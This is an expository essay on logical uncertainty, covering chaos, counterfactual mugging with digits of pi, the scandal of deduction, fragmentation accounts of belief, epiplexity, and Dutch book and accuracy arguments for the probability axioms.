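Chaotic systems are hard to predict even for people who know their laws exactly, so they can look like a source of logical uncertainty. A simple example is the rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then 0.99434496.

Each step multiplies a small error in x by |4 − 8x|, which varies between 0 and 4, but over many steps the error typically grows as if it doubled each time. An error of one part in ten billion in the measured starting value grows to nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 after 33 steps, which makes the prediction worthless. A measurement ten times as precise would extend the forecast by only three or four steps.

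Now suppose she knows that the starting value is exactly 0.3. Rounding errors also double, but she can make them as small as she likes by carrying more digits. To get the value after 1,000 steps right to six decimal places, she needs to carry about 310 digits, which is easy for an ordinary computer. There is also a shortcut. If x = sin²θ, then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ),

so the value after t steps is sin²(2^t θ). She can go straight to step t if she works out θ to enough digits, roughly 0.3 for each step.

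Chaos therefore magnifies empirical uncertainty but need not produce logical uncertainty. Rule 110 is the opposite case, because an agent can know its starting row exactly and still face a long calculation. The chaotic rule becomes a logical problem if the question is about step 10^100, since the shortcut would then require about 3 × 10^99 digits of θ. That question is hard because the step is so remote, as with a remote digit of π.

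### Are they really two kinds?

The test sorts most cases well enough, but people disagree about whether the two kinds of uncertainty should be treated differently. The opening post of *What's the deal with logical uncertainty* argues that the same principles should cover both. It compares the parity of a distant digit of π with a coin that has already landed inside an opaque box. In both cases one of the two alternatives is already false, and the person doesn't know which. Unlimited computing power would reveal only the digit, and a device that could see through the box would reveal only the coin. The post argues that both uncertainties are therefore relative to the person's abilities, whether of calculation or of sight.

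The post partly responds to an argument in *Logical Uncertainty* against giving each parity a credence of 1/2. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. If the digit is odd, then "the digit is even" contradicts arithmetic, so it implies that the bettor will win a billion dollars. If her credence in "even" is 1/2, she should apparently pay up to $500 million for the bet. The post replies that the same reasoning would apply to the coin, because if it landed heads, then "tails" contradicts the facts and also implies every statement.

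The argument about the billion dollars fails for the digit because the bettor can't use the contradiction until she has found it. To derive the prize from "even", she needs a proof that the digit is odd, and once she has that proof her credence in "even" should be 0. (The standard laws of probability also condemn her credence of 1/2 as incoherent, but for a reason that does not depend on this bet.)

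Conditional credences are a more serious problem for the view that the two kinds of uncertainty are alike. When a person supposes that a coin landed tails, she can consider the consistent worlds where it did and ask what else is true in them. A participant in the discussion objects that a false mathematical statement is true in no consistent world. For example, P = NP is the unproved claim that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Someone might ask what credence to have in P = NP given that the trillionth digit of π is odd. If the digit is actually even, there are no consistent worlds to consider, and it is unclear what could determine the answer.

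The original poster answers that nobody can construct a complete world like ours in which the coin landed the other way either. Such a world would need different air currents and a different past to produce them. People still give the coin a credence of 1/2, even though nobody has described such a world to them. For the digit, a person can consider all the other digits she knows equally little about and expect about half of them to be odd.

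This is a good answer for a single digit. It is much less helpful for P = NP, which has no large class of similar statements with known answers, and the poster concedes that P = NP is a more complex problem. A person can also imagine that a coin landed the other way up and keep nearly all her other beliefs, because few of them depend on how it landed. But if she supposes that a theorem is false, she also has to decide which of the facts that prove it to give up.

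Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, takes up Hacking's proposal and treats both learning facts and learning what follows from them as ruling out possibilities. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2026) doubts that this fits ordinary mistakes. He once failed to notice that his chess move allowed an easy checkmate. The account seems to imply that he gave some credence to an impossible situation in which the move was safe. He considers what that situation could have been, perhaps one in which his opponent's bishop couldn't move, and finds no plausible answer. He thinks he already had the information and failed to access it. His example is convincing for a blunder by someone who never considered the danger, but less so for a bettor who is consciously considering whether a digit is odd or even and can't tell which.

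The two kinds of uncertainty differ more clearly in how thinking affects them. As another participant in the discussion points out, someone who is empirically uncertain can stop making observations and think for as long as she likes about what her evidence supports. If she is logically uncertain, thinking itself gives her new results, including some she was not looking for. She can't work out the ideal response to what she knows before deciding whether to learn more, because working it out is a way of learning more.

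MacFie identifies another difference, in how such credences can be judged. The ideal credence in a single mathematical statement is always 1 or 0, and some trivial program prints the correct one without doing any mathematics. It therefore makes sense only to compare *methods* of assigning credences across a class of questions, taking into account how much computation they need. Because of such differences, MacFie does not assume that the rules for empirical uncertainty carry over, but keeps the idea that a credence expresses which bets a person considers fair and works out what rules those bets should follow.

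### Paying for a digit of π

The distinction may also affect what a person should do. *Counterfactual mugging* is a thought experiment about Omega, an honest being who predicts people's choices reliably. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the person for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 after tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

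1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950,

and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. But suppose Omega arrives and tells her that the coin landed tails. Paying now costs her $100 and gains her nothing.

People who would pay argue that she would have agreed in advance to pay if given the chance, and that a consistent person keeps to the plan she would have chosen. People who would refuse reply that the plan was good only while she didn't know how the coin had landed.

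In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Vladimir Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of π, which is 8. Because the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to anyone who would hand over $100 in the even case. Before calculating the digit, a person who thinks odd and even equally likely again expects to gain $4,950 by being someone who pays. But after she calculates it, she knows that the digit could never have been odd, so she could never have won the $10,000.

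Nesov argues that this should make no difference, and uses the next digit, a 5, to explain how Omega makes its prediction. Since that digit is odd, Omega has to work out whether the person would have paid if it were even. Omega can't find out by running her decision procedure unchanged, because the procedure would calculate a 5. Instead, Omega replaces the step that calculates the parity with "even" and runs the edited procedure. To predict what she would do if a coin had landed the other way, Omega similarly edits what she knows about the coin.

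Wei Dai posed a related problem in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). One agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. Omega finds that the millionth digit of π is odd, so it gives the first agent control of a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, the second agent would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. Before either knew the digit, both would have agreed to hand over control if they won it, since each would have exchanged an even chance of 10^10 for an even chance of 10^20. Dai asks whether the first agent should honor that deal now and, if so, whether it should also honor deals it would have made before it knew that 1 + 1 = 2.

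A participant in the discussion of Dai's problem argues for paying Omega. In the argument, a program that can't yet calculate the digit has to write a successor, which will face Omega and pass on any winnings. The successor will have time to calculate the digit, but Omega will ask it for money only if the digit has the losing parity. The program therefore only has to decide whether the successor pays when asked. Choosing "pay" means accepting a bet that wins $10,000 on one parity and loses $100 on the other, and a program that gives each parity a credence of 1/2 should accept. If a good agent always does what it would have committed itself to doing, it should pay even after it has calculated the digit.

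*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) similarly concludes that if an agent must choose a decision procedure before it can calculate the digit, it would probably want one that pays even when shown a proof of the digit's parity. An "updateless" agent judges its plans by the credences it started with, whatever it has learned since.

The main argument against paying is that the agent learns different things from the coin and the digit. When it sees tails, it learns which of two possible situations it is in, and the other situation still counts when it evaluates its plan. When it calculates the digit, it learns that the other situation does not exist, so money won there is worth nothing. Refusing is right if a plan's value should reflect the agent's credences after the calculation, but agents who refuse do worse by their credences before it. One participant in the discussion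 changed sides more than once and ended up unsure how to think about such decisions.

Some of the appeal of paying may come from an assumption about how Omega chose the digit. If Omega picked the position at random, that choice serves as the coin toss, and paying is a good plan for the same reason as with a coin. If it chose the 10,000th digit because it knew that digit was even, anyone who pays simply loses $100. Nesov intends neither. Omega runs the game whatever the digit is, and only the person's ignorance of mathematics makes winning seem possible.

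A critic in the discussion of Nesov's post asks whether she should still pay if Omega replaces the digit with the number 0. Omega would ask for $100 because 0 is even, and assure her that it would have paid $10,000 if 0 had been odd. Hardly anyone would want to pay. But "the 10,000th digit of π is odd" is just as false as "0 is odd", and may be just as obviously false to someone who can calculate the digit in her head, so it is hard to see why the two cases should be treated differently.

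The critic concludes that the question of what a person would do if 1 were even has no objective answer, and that any answer Omega computes will depend on how Omega works. The critic makes an exception for a version in which Omega predicts only what she would do if someone *told* her that the digit was even. Omega can then run her decision procedure on that message, whether or not it is true. But if she always checks such claims herself, Omega may predict that she would notice the error.

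Nesov replies that the digit and 0 differ only in degree. Everything a program knows about the 10,000th digit may come from one procedure, in which case Omega can change that procedure's output and leave the rest alone. Facts as basic as whether 1 is even affect far more of what the program does, so they are harder to change, but Nesov thinks changing them is still meaningful.

A rule based on the lengths of proofs would separate these cases more sharply. Omega could suppose that an odd digit is even and accept the conclusion "she pays" only if it has a proof much shorter than the shortest proof that the digit is odd. For a very remote digit, the proof that it is odd is long, so a proof that she pays could easily be short enough. The proof that 1 is odd takes a single line, so no proof about what she would do if 1 were even could be short enough.

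## If the description already fixes the answer, what does working it out add?

Philosophers often measure information by the possibilities it excludes. If Ann learns that the box holds one of two machines, she can exclude all other machines, and if she then learns which of the two it holds, she can exclude one more. A complete description of the world excludes every world but one. An agent who is certain of that description therefore seems to have all the information about her world, yet she may calculate for a week and learn something she didn't know.

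Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of information leads to the same puzzle. Shannon defined the *entropy* of an uncertain quantity X as

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

No code can tell a receiver the value of X in fewer bits (binary digits), on average, than the entropy of X. If each chute has a probability of 1/2 for Ann, the entropy is 1 bit. But once the machine is fixed, the correct chute has a probability of 1, and since log₂ 1 = 0, the entropy is zero. Ben has the blueprint, so in Shannon's terms he has nothing left to learn. A friend with a copy of the blueprint would need no message from him, because she could trace the ball herself. The row of Rule 110 after a billion steps likewise has zero entropy for anyone who has the rule and the starting row, even though finding a single cell in that row may take 10^18 updates.

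*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with AlphaZero, which learned to play chess at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. The rules of chess and the learning procedure are simple to describe, but the trained network takes up megabytes. By Shannon's measure, AlphaZero seems to have learned almost nothing. The same seems true by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, because the rules and the learning procedure together already make up a short program that prints the network.

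### The scandal of deduction

Deductive arguments raise the same difficulty. The premises of a valid argument already exclude everything that its conclusion excludes, so proving theorems seems to add no information. Hintikka called this the *scandal of deduction* and responded by counting information in two ways. As he explains in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, a statement can exclude alternatives that still look possible until someone draws the inferences that rule them out. Measures of *surface information* include these apparent alternatives, while measures of *depth information* leave them out. In the world whose number starts at 27, "the number never exceeds 9,000" looks possible until someone has traced 77 steps. Tracing them increases surface information but not depth information.

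D'Agostino and Larese (2023) find conceptual and technical difficulties in this account. Hintikka was mainly interested in arguments that must introduce new individuals to reach a conclusion, as a proof in geometry may need an extra line that the theorem doesn't mention. Reasoning that only combines whole statements with "and", "or" and "not" introduces no new individuals, so it adds no surface information, though it can take an enormous amount of work.

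In *The enduring scandal of deduction*, D'Agostino and Floridi (2009) grade such reasoning by its use of "virtual information", which a reasoner doesn't have but temporarily assumes, as when she supposes first that a statement is true and then that it is false. The more deeply she nests these suppositions, the more computation she needs. This grading covers the cases that Hintikka's measure misses, but it doesn't account for the number of steps. Following the number from 27 requires no suppositions, so those 77 steps would get the same lowest grade as 77 billion steps.

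### A checkmate and a sum of digits

Schwarz offers two everyday examples that any answer should fit, one of which is the missed checkmate. Afterwards, a friend could have explained to him that his opponent would move a bishop, leaving him two possible replies, each of which allowed a particular mating move. None of this would have been news to him, since he knew how all the pieces moved.

The other example is the rule that a whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Schwarz explained it to his 10-year-old daughter with a two-digit number whose digits are a and b:

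10a + b = 9a + (a + b).

A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b). For instance, 57 is 45 + 12. Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 3, so the number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. According to Schwarz, his daughter could not have said "oh, I didn't know that" at any step of the explanation, but she did not know this rule until he had explained it.

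### Not knowing what a sentence expresses

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker identifies what a person believes with the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. Bjerring and Tang (2023) explain in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that he has a reason for this besides its mathematical neatness. He thinks that believing something means being in a state that, under good conditions, people are in only when it is true. A state that tracks one fact in this way also tracks any other fact that holds in every world where the first does.

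It follows that everyone believes every mathematical truth, because all of them hold in every possible world and so express the same proposition. Stalnaker explains apparent ignorance of mathematics by saying that people don't know which sentences express that proposition. Schwarz illustrates this with a man who walks around in a T-shirt and says he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He is confident that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, so his uncertainty is about the Fahrenheit scale.

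The divisibility rule is about notation, so it seems at first to fit Stalnaker's account. In base 8, twelve is written "14", and those digits add up to 5. But Schwarz's daughter already knew how decimal notation works, so her father did not tell her anything new about that either. The chess example is a bigger problem for Stalnaker, because a player can blunder without putting anything into words. Bjerring and Tang report a similar objection from the philosopher Mark Jago, who doubts that failing to spot a winning strategy is just a gap in knowledge of language.

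Stalnaker himself recognized another problem. Suppose a student knows that each axiom of a logical system expresses a truth, and that its rule of inference leads only from truths to truths. These facts about sentences imply that every theorem of the system expresses a truth. If she knew everything that follows from what she knows, she could recognize every theorem, which no student can do.

Stalnaker's answer implies that an agent can be certain that a complete description of her world is true, yet not know everything that follows from it, only by not fully understanding it. If she did fully understand it, the world it describes would be the only possibility left, and she would know everything about that world. This implication seems wrong for the world of the number 27, because anyone who can halve and triple numbers understands its description.

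### Information in separate pieces

To account for the student and her theorems, Stalnaker added that people keep information in separate *fragments*. David Lewis had described an example from his own beliefs in *Logic for equivocators* (1982). He used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Each belief could guide him on some occasions as long as he never put all three together.

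In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) compare an ordinary phone book with the "reverse" phone books that computer hackers prized in the early 1980s. Both contain the same listings, but the reverse book sorts them by number, so a hacker could quickly find out whose number he had. Memory can work similarly. Many people who can spell "dreamt" get stuck when asked for an English word ending in "mt". Elga and Rayo represent such a person with an *access table*, which lists the information she can use in each kind of situation. The spelling of "dreamt" appears in the row for writing an essay but not in the row for solving the puzzle.

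Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, extend this to logic by giving each row its own set of credences. They argue that a single set would not be enough. If one statement obviously implies another, a sensible person should have at least as much credence in the second as in the first. A proof is a chain of obvious steps from A₁ to Aₙ, so her credences q should satisfy

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ).

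Anyone whose single set of credences respects every obvious step must therefore respect the whole proof, however long. If a person has several sets, each needs to respect only the steps that the person is attending to at the time.

In their example, an associate of Professor Moriarty offers Dr. Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about sun (S) and wind (W) is true:

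((S and not W) or S) and not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W).

If Watson made a snap judgement and gave the sentence a credence of 0.2, the bet would look like an expected profit of £15. Instead he considers one part at a time. He sees that the first part is true exactly when it is sunny and the last part exactly when it is windy, while the middle part denies that it is both. Each part he attends to gives him access to a little more information about how "and", "or" and "not" work in it, and he adds this to every row of his table. He ends up giving the sentence a credence of 0 and declining the bet, though he has learned nothing about the weather. Elga and Rayo accept that someone might prefer to call what he gained "semantic" information, so their account still relies partly on Stalnaker's idea about sentences.

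Fragmentation fits both of Schwarz's examples better than ignorance of language does. His daughter may have used her knowledge of place value when reading numbers and of the nine times table when multiplying, without ever combining the two. The chess player may likewise have known about the bishop and about his own two replies without connecting them.

Schwarz objects that people in such cases can usually combine two or three of the relevant facts but not seven or eight. An access table could record this. If a player can combine any three of eight facts, the table might have a row for each of the 56 groups of three and no row for all eight. But the table would not explain why the limit was three. Elga and Rayo's account of reasoning doesn't explain it either, because they assume for simplicity that Watson never forgets a step. With a perfect memory, he could work through eight facts as surely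 as three, though more slowly.

Bjerring and Tang object that each fragment is still logically omniscient. If a person holds even two premises and a couple of rules of inference in one fragment, she knows in that fragment everything that follows from them. Any competent chess player can surely hold all the rules of the game in one fragment, so that fragment would contain the answer to whether White can force a win. If her knowledge were instead so scattered that no fragment held both the premises and the rules of inference, nothing would guarantee that she could draw even the simplest conclusions. For example, she might believe that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, without concluding that it has many fountains.

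The objection is particularly strong for short world-descriptions, because they contain so little information to scatter. The description of the number world fits into two sentences. Elga and Rayo could reply that the agent lacks access to how the rule applies to 82, 41 and the numbers after them, and gains it only by attending to each in turn. If so, whether she "knows" the description depends on the purpose. She knows it well enough to say what the number will be two seconds from now, but not to say whether it will ever exceed 9,000.

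### Information in the wrong form

Schwarz thinks the problem is more general than failing to combine pieces of information. People store information in many formats and may need it in another. Converting it may be too hard, or the relevant part of memory may be poorly indexed. The chess player knows how each piece moves, but he needs to know which of his moves are safe. Schwarz's daughter knew what the digits of a number stood for, but she needed a test she could apply to the digits themselves. This could also explain the limit on how many facts people can combine, since converting eight facts at once takes more work than converting three.

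*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* also distinguishes fragmentation from an alternative account of limited access. Elga and Rayo deliberately do not specify which mental mechanisms underlie an access table. Schwarz wants a model of how people store and retrieve information, preferably one that does not depend on the details of any particular kind of mind, but he isn't sure that such a model exists.

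On his view, an agent who is certain of her world-description already knows, in a sense, everything that follows from it, but she can't use most of it. This suits a child who needs only a few lines of explanation much better than it suits Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. As Bjerring and Tang point out, Wiles could be certain of the axioms of arithmetic without being certain of the theorem, even if it follows from them. It would be strange to describe his years of work as retrieving something he already knew. Wiles and Schwarz's daughter differ mainly in how much reasoning they needed, which neither fragments nor formats measure.

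### Information for an observer with limited time

Cryptographers have measured unpredictability in terms of computation since 1982, when Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali, and separately Andrew Yao, published the basic ideas. A pseudorandom generator is secure if no fast (polynomial-time) program can reliably distinguish its output from a truly random string. Yao proved that this is equivalent to saying that no fast program can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing.

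Suppose such a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a string of a million bits. The string's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the whole string. As with the gambler's simulated coin tosses, the first thousand bits almost certainly determine the seed, and therefore the other 999,000 bits. The gambler could have searched through her seeds, but this generator has about 10^77, far too many to try. If the generator is secure and an observer has no other way to find the seed, the observer can't predict the next bit noticeably better than chance.

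Finzi and colleagues turn this into a measure of information. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to possible data within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))].

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data X using that program. For the best program, the first term is called *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity", and measures how much structure an observer with that time limit can extract, and the second is called *time-bounded entropy* and measures how much remains unpredictable to that observer.

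For a generator that turns k random bits into n, they prove that the time-bounded entropy for fast observers is greater than

n − 2 − nε,

where ε is the tiny advantage that a fast program might have in recognizing the output. The epiplexity stays close to a constant, so the string looks almost completely random and has almost no structure to learn. In their terms, running the generator creates nearly n − k bits of information, although Shannon's theory says that a deterministic procedure can't create any. The result assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

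Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict what rows of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps of each of three cellular automata. Given the starting row, the final row has zero Shannon entropy in all three cases. The models quickly learned Rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, and made no progress on Rule 30, whose output looks random. On Rule 54 they improved slowly. The estimated epiplexity was therefore high for Rule 54 and low for the other two, even though the three rules are equally short and ran for the same number of steps.

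However, the models had to discover the rules from examples, so part of what they lacked was the world-description itself. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code. Similarly, an agent with a complete world-description could quickly compute the pseudorandom string, because the seed would be part of the starting state. She would still be stuck on calculations that are slow even with all the inputs, and she might still benefit from learning about structure. In Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, certain groups of cells move and collide in regular ways. An observer who lacks the time to simulate every cell can use these groups to make predictions.

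With this measure of information, we can say that an agent knows her world-description but not its consequences, without supposing that she misunderstands it or has split it into fragments. What she can predict depends on how much time she has to calculate. But the measure, like MacFie's comparison of methods, makes sense only for large collections of answers. The time-bounded entropy of whether the number that starts at 27 ever exceeds 9,000 is zero, like the Shannon entropy, because a program that just prints "yes" is right, even if the observer doesn't know that.

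## Why do the laws of probability leave no room for it?

Shannon's formula gives the correct chute a probability of 1, but Ben's credence in it is 1/2. That credence violates the laws of probability, as a short proof shows.

### From the axioms to omniscience

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states the laws as three axioms:

1. P(A) is between 0 and 1.
2. If A is a tautology, P(A) = 1.
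3. If A and B are incompatible, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

A tautology is a statement that is true just because of how "and", "or" and "not" work, such as "it will rain or it won't". Two statements are incompatible if they can't both be true.

Suppose that A entails B, meaning that B is a logical consequence of A. Then A and not-B are incompatible, so

P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A or not-B) ≤ 1.

Since "B or not-B" is a tautology and its two halves are incompatible, P(not-B) = 1 − P(B). Substituting this into the first line gives

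P(A) ≤ P(B).

Let D be a complete description of the world and C anything that follows from it. P(C) is at least P(D), so if P(D) = 1, then P(C) = 1. An agent who is certain of the description must therefore be certain of all its consequences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) uses the name "No Drop" for the rule that P(A) ≤ P(B) when A entails B, and illustrates it with the novelist George Eliot. Anyone who is more confident that she wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five has made an obvious mistake. But the rule also follows when the entailment is not obvious. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, stress that it holds however difficult it is to see that B follows from A. They identify it as one of two main sources of logical omniscience, along with the requirement to be certain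 of every tautology.

The rule also applies to people who are unsure which description is true. Carla had a credence of 0.7 that her box held M1. If M1 in fact sends the ball left and M2 sends it right, the laws require her credence in "left" to be 0.7. She got 0.48 by ordinary probability arithmetic, but she used intermediate credences about what each blueprint implied, where the laws allow only 1 and 0.

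Some authors replace "tautology" in the second axiom with "logical truth", a wider class that includes truths depending on words such as "all" and "some". The narrower version is no more lenient here, because the derivation uses only the tautology "B or not-B", which nobody finds difficult. The demanding word is "incompatible", though a lenient theorist could read it narrowly too, counting two statements as incompatible only if the rules for "and", "or" and "not" prevent both from being true.

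This would permit less ignorance than one might expect. In the world whose number starts at 27, the number never exceeds 14 binary digits in the first 77 seconds. One could therefore describe those seconds with a few thousand statements of the form "after 12 seconds, the third digit is 1", joined by "and", "or" and "not". The peak of 9,232 follows from that description by the rules for those three words alone, so anyone certain of the description would still have to be certain of the peak.

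### A constant has the same value in every state

Statisticians usually begin with a set of possible *states*, each of which settles every question in the problem. A statement corresponds to the set of states in which it is true, and its probability is the total weight of that set. If A entails B, every state in A's set is also in B's, so B must be at least as probable as A.

In this model, an uncertain quantity is a function that assigns a number to each state. Tomorrow's rainfall varies from state to state, but π has the same value in all of them. Its sixth decimal is 2, so "the sixth decimal of π is 2" is true in every state and has probability 1, whatever weights the states have. "The sixth decimal of π is 7" is true in no state, so its probability is always 0.

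The model does little harm in the problems people first used it for. In Pettigrew's example, someone tosses a coin 20 times to decide between two hypotheses about its bias. She can easily see how the possible results relate to each other and to the hypotheses, so it is reasonable to expect her to be certain of those relationships.

In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane published an example that makes the harm easier to see. A point lands at random inside a circle, and a bettor is offered a bet that it will fall in a square whose corners touch the circle. If the circle's radius is r, the square has area 2r² and the circle has area πr², so the probability is 2/π. The bookmaker's odds are .63662 to .36338, so the bettor risks 63.662 cents to win 36.338 cents and must decide whether that is fair.

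Suppose she knows that π begins 3.14159 but is unsure of the next digit. If it is 0, the probability is more than .63662 and the bet favors her. If it is 1, the answer depends on later digits. If it is 2 or more, the probability is less than .63662 and the bet favors the bookmaker. The digit is 2, so the probability is about .6366198, and she would lose about 23 cents on average if the two stakes totaled $1 million.

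The loss is tiny, but the bettor's difficulty extends beyond pure mathematics. She understands the geometry and knows exactly how the point is chosen, yet she can't say what probability a physical event has. The model gives her no way to average over the ten possible digits, because nine of them correspond to no state.

Bruno de Finetti's betting game leads to the same result. A player names a price for an uncertain quantity, and her opponent may buy or sell it at that price. Someone who considers all ten digits equally likely might price the sixth decimal of π at $4.50, with each unit worth a dollar. The digit is 2, so the opponent would sell it to her and she would lose $2.50 in every state. Only a price of $2 would protect her, so she has to know the digit before she can have a coherent opinion about it. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane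 (2019) connect this game to Savage's challenge, which they describe as how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn from "mere thinking and/or computing".

Bayes' rule can't describe such learning if the starting credences are coherent, because it never changes a credence of 0 or 1. The student who consulted a calculator about the millionth digit of π used the rule correctly to raise her credence from 1/2 to 0.99, but her starting credence of 1/2 already violated the laws of probability. Skipper and Bjerring point out that the orthodox theory allows for learning from observation but not for learning logic, because it treats every agent as already knowing all of logic.

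### The betting argument

Philosophers have two main arguments for the axioms. Anyone who thinks the axioms are wrong for people like Ben, and wants to relax them, has to say where those arguments fail.

Frank Ramsey and de Finetti developed the Dutch book argument in the 1920s and 1930s. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable by the agent's own credences, that together lose money whatever happens. In Pettigrew's presentation, the argument has three premises besides the mathematics:

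1. A person with credence p in a statement should pay any amount below p dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise.
2. Credences are irrational if they commit a person to a set of bets that loses money in every relevant possible world, since she would do better in all of them by refusing.
3. The relevant possible worlds are the logically possible ones.

De Finetti proved that credences that break the laws of probability always commit a person to a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, and that credences that obey the laws never do. It follows that rational credences obey the laws.

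Suppose Ben's blueprint implies that the ball will come out on the left. He is certain of the blueprint but has a credence of 0.5 in "right". He should therefore pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the ball comes out on the right. If the blueprint is correct, that ticket can't pay out.

The "right" ticket could still pay in a world where the blueprint is wrong. To cover those worlds, a bookmaker sells Ben that ticket for 49 cents and, for 99 cents, a second ticket that pays $1 if the blueprint is correct. Ben buys both for $1.48. The tickets can't both pay in any logically possible world, because a correct blueprint means that the ball goes left. Ben therefore gets back at most $1 and loses at least 48 cents.

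### The accuracy argument

Some philosophers doubt that having a credence commits a person to betting on it. The person may dislike gambling or distrust whoever offers the bet. In 1998 James Joyce proposed an argument based on how close credences come to the truth, rather than on betting.

A common measure of inaccuracy is squared error. If a statement is true, a credence of q in it has an error of (1 − q)², and if the statement is false, the error is q². The error of several credences is the sum of their separate errors. The argument then runs as follows:

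1. Squared error, or another measure that shares certain properties with it, is the right way to measure inaccuracy.
2. Credences are irrational if some alternative set of credences is more accurate in every relevant possible world.
3. The relevant possible worlds are the logically possible ones.

The most important of those properties is that each credence must expect itself to be the most accurate. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain expects a credence of q to have a squared error of

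0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q²,

which is smallest when q = 0.7. If she measured the plain distance from the truth instead, the expected error would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q. This is smallest when q = 1, so the measure would push her to be certain of rain when her evidence only made it likely.

In every logically possible world where Ben's blueprint is correct, his credence of 0.5 in "left" has a squared error of 0.25, while a credence of 1 would have none. A complete comparison must also include worlds where the blueprint is wrong, and score his credence in the blueprint. The table compares Ben's credences with an alternative that gives 0.75 to both the blueprint and "left".

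| World | Error of Ben's credences (1 and 0.5) | Error of the alternative (0.75 and 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint correct, ball goes left | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Blueprint wrong, ball goes left | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Blueprint wrong, ball goes right | 1.25 | 1.125 |

The alternative is more accurate in all three worlds, so Ben's credences are irrational by this standard. The argument doesn't require him to adopt 0.75, because he could instead become certain of "left", and then no alternative would be more accurate in every world.

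Pettigrew cites a 2009 theorem by Joel Predd and colleagues that holds for every permitted measure of accuracy. It implies that a bookmaker could construct a Dutch book against a set of credences exactly when some alternative set is more accurate in every world. The accuracy argument therefore rules out the same credences as the Dutch book argument, without relying on bets.

### The world that both arguments leave out

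The table has no row for a world in which the blueprint is correct and the ball goes right. If it had one, Ben's error in that row would be 0.25 and the alternative's would be 0.625, so the alternative would no longer be better in every row. The bookmaker's scheme would also fail in that world, because both tickets would pay and Ben would profit by 52 cents.

Both arguments therefore need the premise that only logically possible worlds count. Pettigrew shows that they depend on it in general. If we list the truth values of a person's statements in each relevant world, with 1 for true and 0 for false, her credences are safe from both arguments exactly when they are a weighted average of those lists. Ben's credences of 1 and 0.5 are halfway between (1, 1) and (1, 0), and (1, 0) describes the omitted world. Pettigrew credits Hacking with noticing that the Dutch book argument depends on this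 premise. Hacking's remedy is to count such a world until Ben rules it out.

The usual presentations build the premise into their definitions. For instance, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a state of the world, for someone who accepts classical logic, as an assignment of truth values that is consistent under that logic. The definition is natural, but it rules out logical uncertainty before the argument starts.

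Some limit on the relevant worlds is necessary, but not every limit is fair. Counting only the actual world, a proposal Pettigrew considers, would confuse bad luck with bad reasoning, because anyone who chose an option that turned out worse than another would be irrational. Hacking's observation also shows why theorists settled on the logically possible worlds. To derive the standard laws, they must count no other worlds, and to prove that everyone who obeys the laws is safe, they must count every logically possible world. The logically possible worlds are therefore the right choice for anyone who already wants the standard laws, but this gives no independent reason to want those laws.

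The best independent reason is that Ben's "right" ticket could never have paid, whereas a ticket on a losing horse might have paid. That difference is real, but Ben can't use it to decide what to buy, because he doesn't know whether "left" or "right" is the impossible one.

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox gave a third defense of the laws, deriving them from requirements on how degrees of plausibility should combine rather than from bets or measures of error. His derivation doesn't help Ben either, because Cox treated logically equivalent statements as interchangeable. Every logical truth is equivalent to "B or not-B", so under Cox's rules anyone certain of that simple statement must be certain of them all.

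### An opponent who has only calculated

A Dutch book is supposed to expose a fault in the agent's credences, not a shortage of information. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.6 in "left" and 0.6 in "right". A bookmaker can sell her a ticket on each for 59 cents, collect $1.18 and pay out $1. All he needs to know about the machine is that the ball comes out of exactly one chute. But someone who had secretly looked inside the box could take money from Ann even if her credences were coherent, and nobody would call her irrational for losing it.

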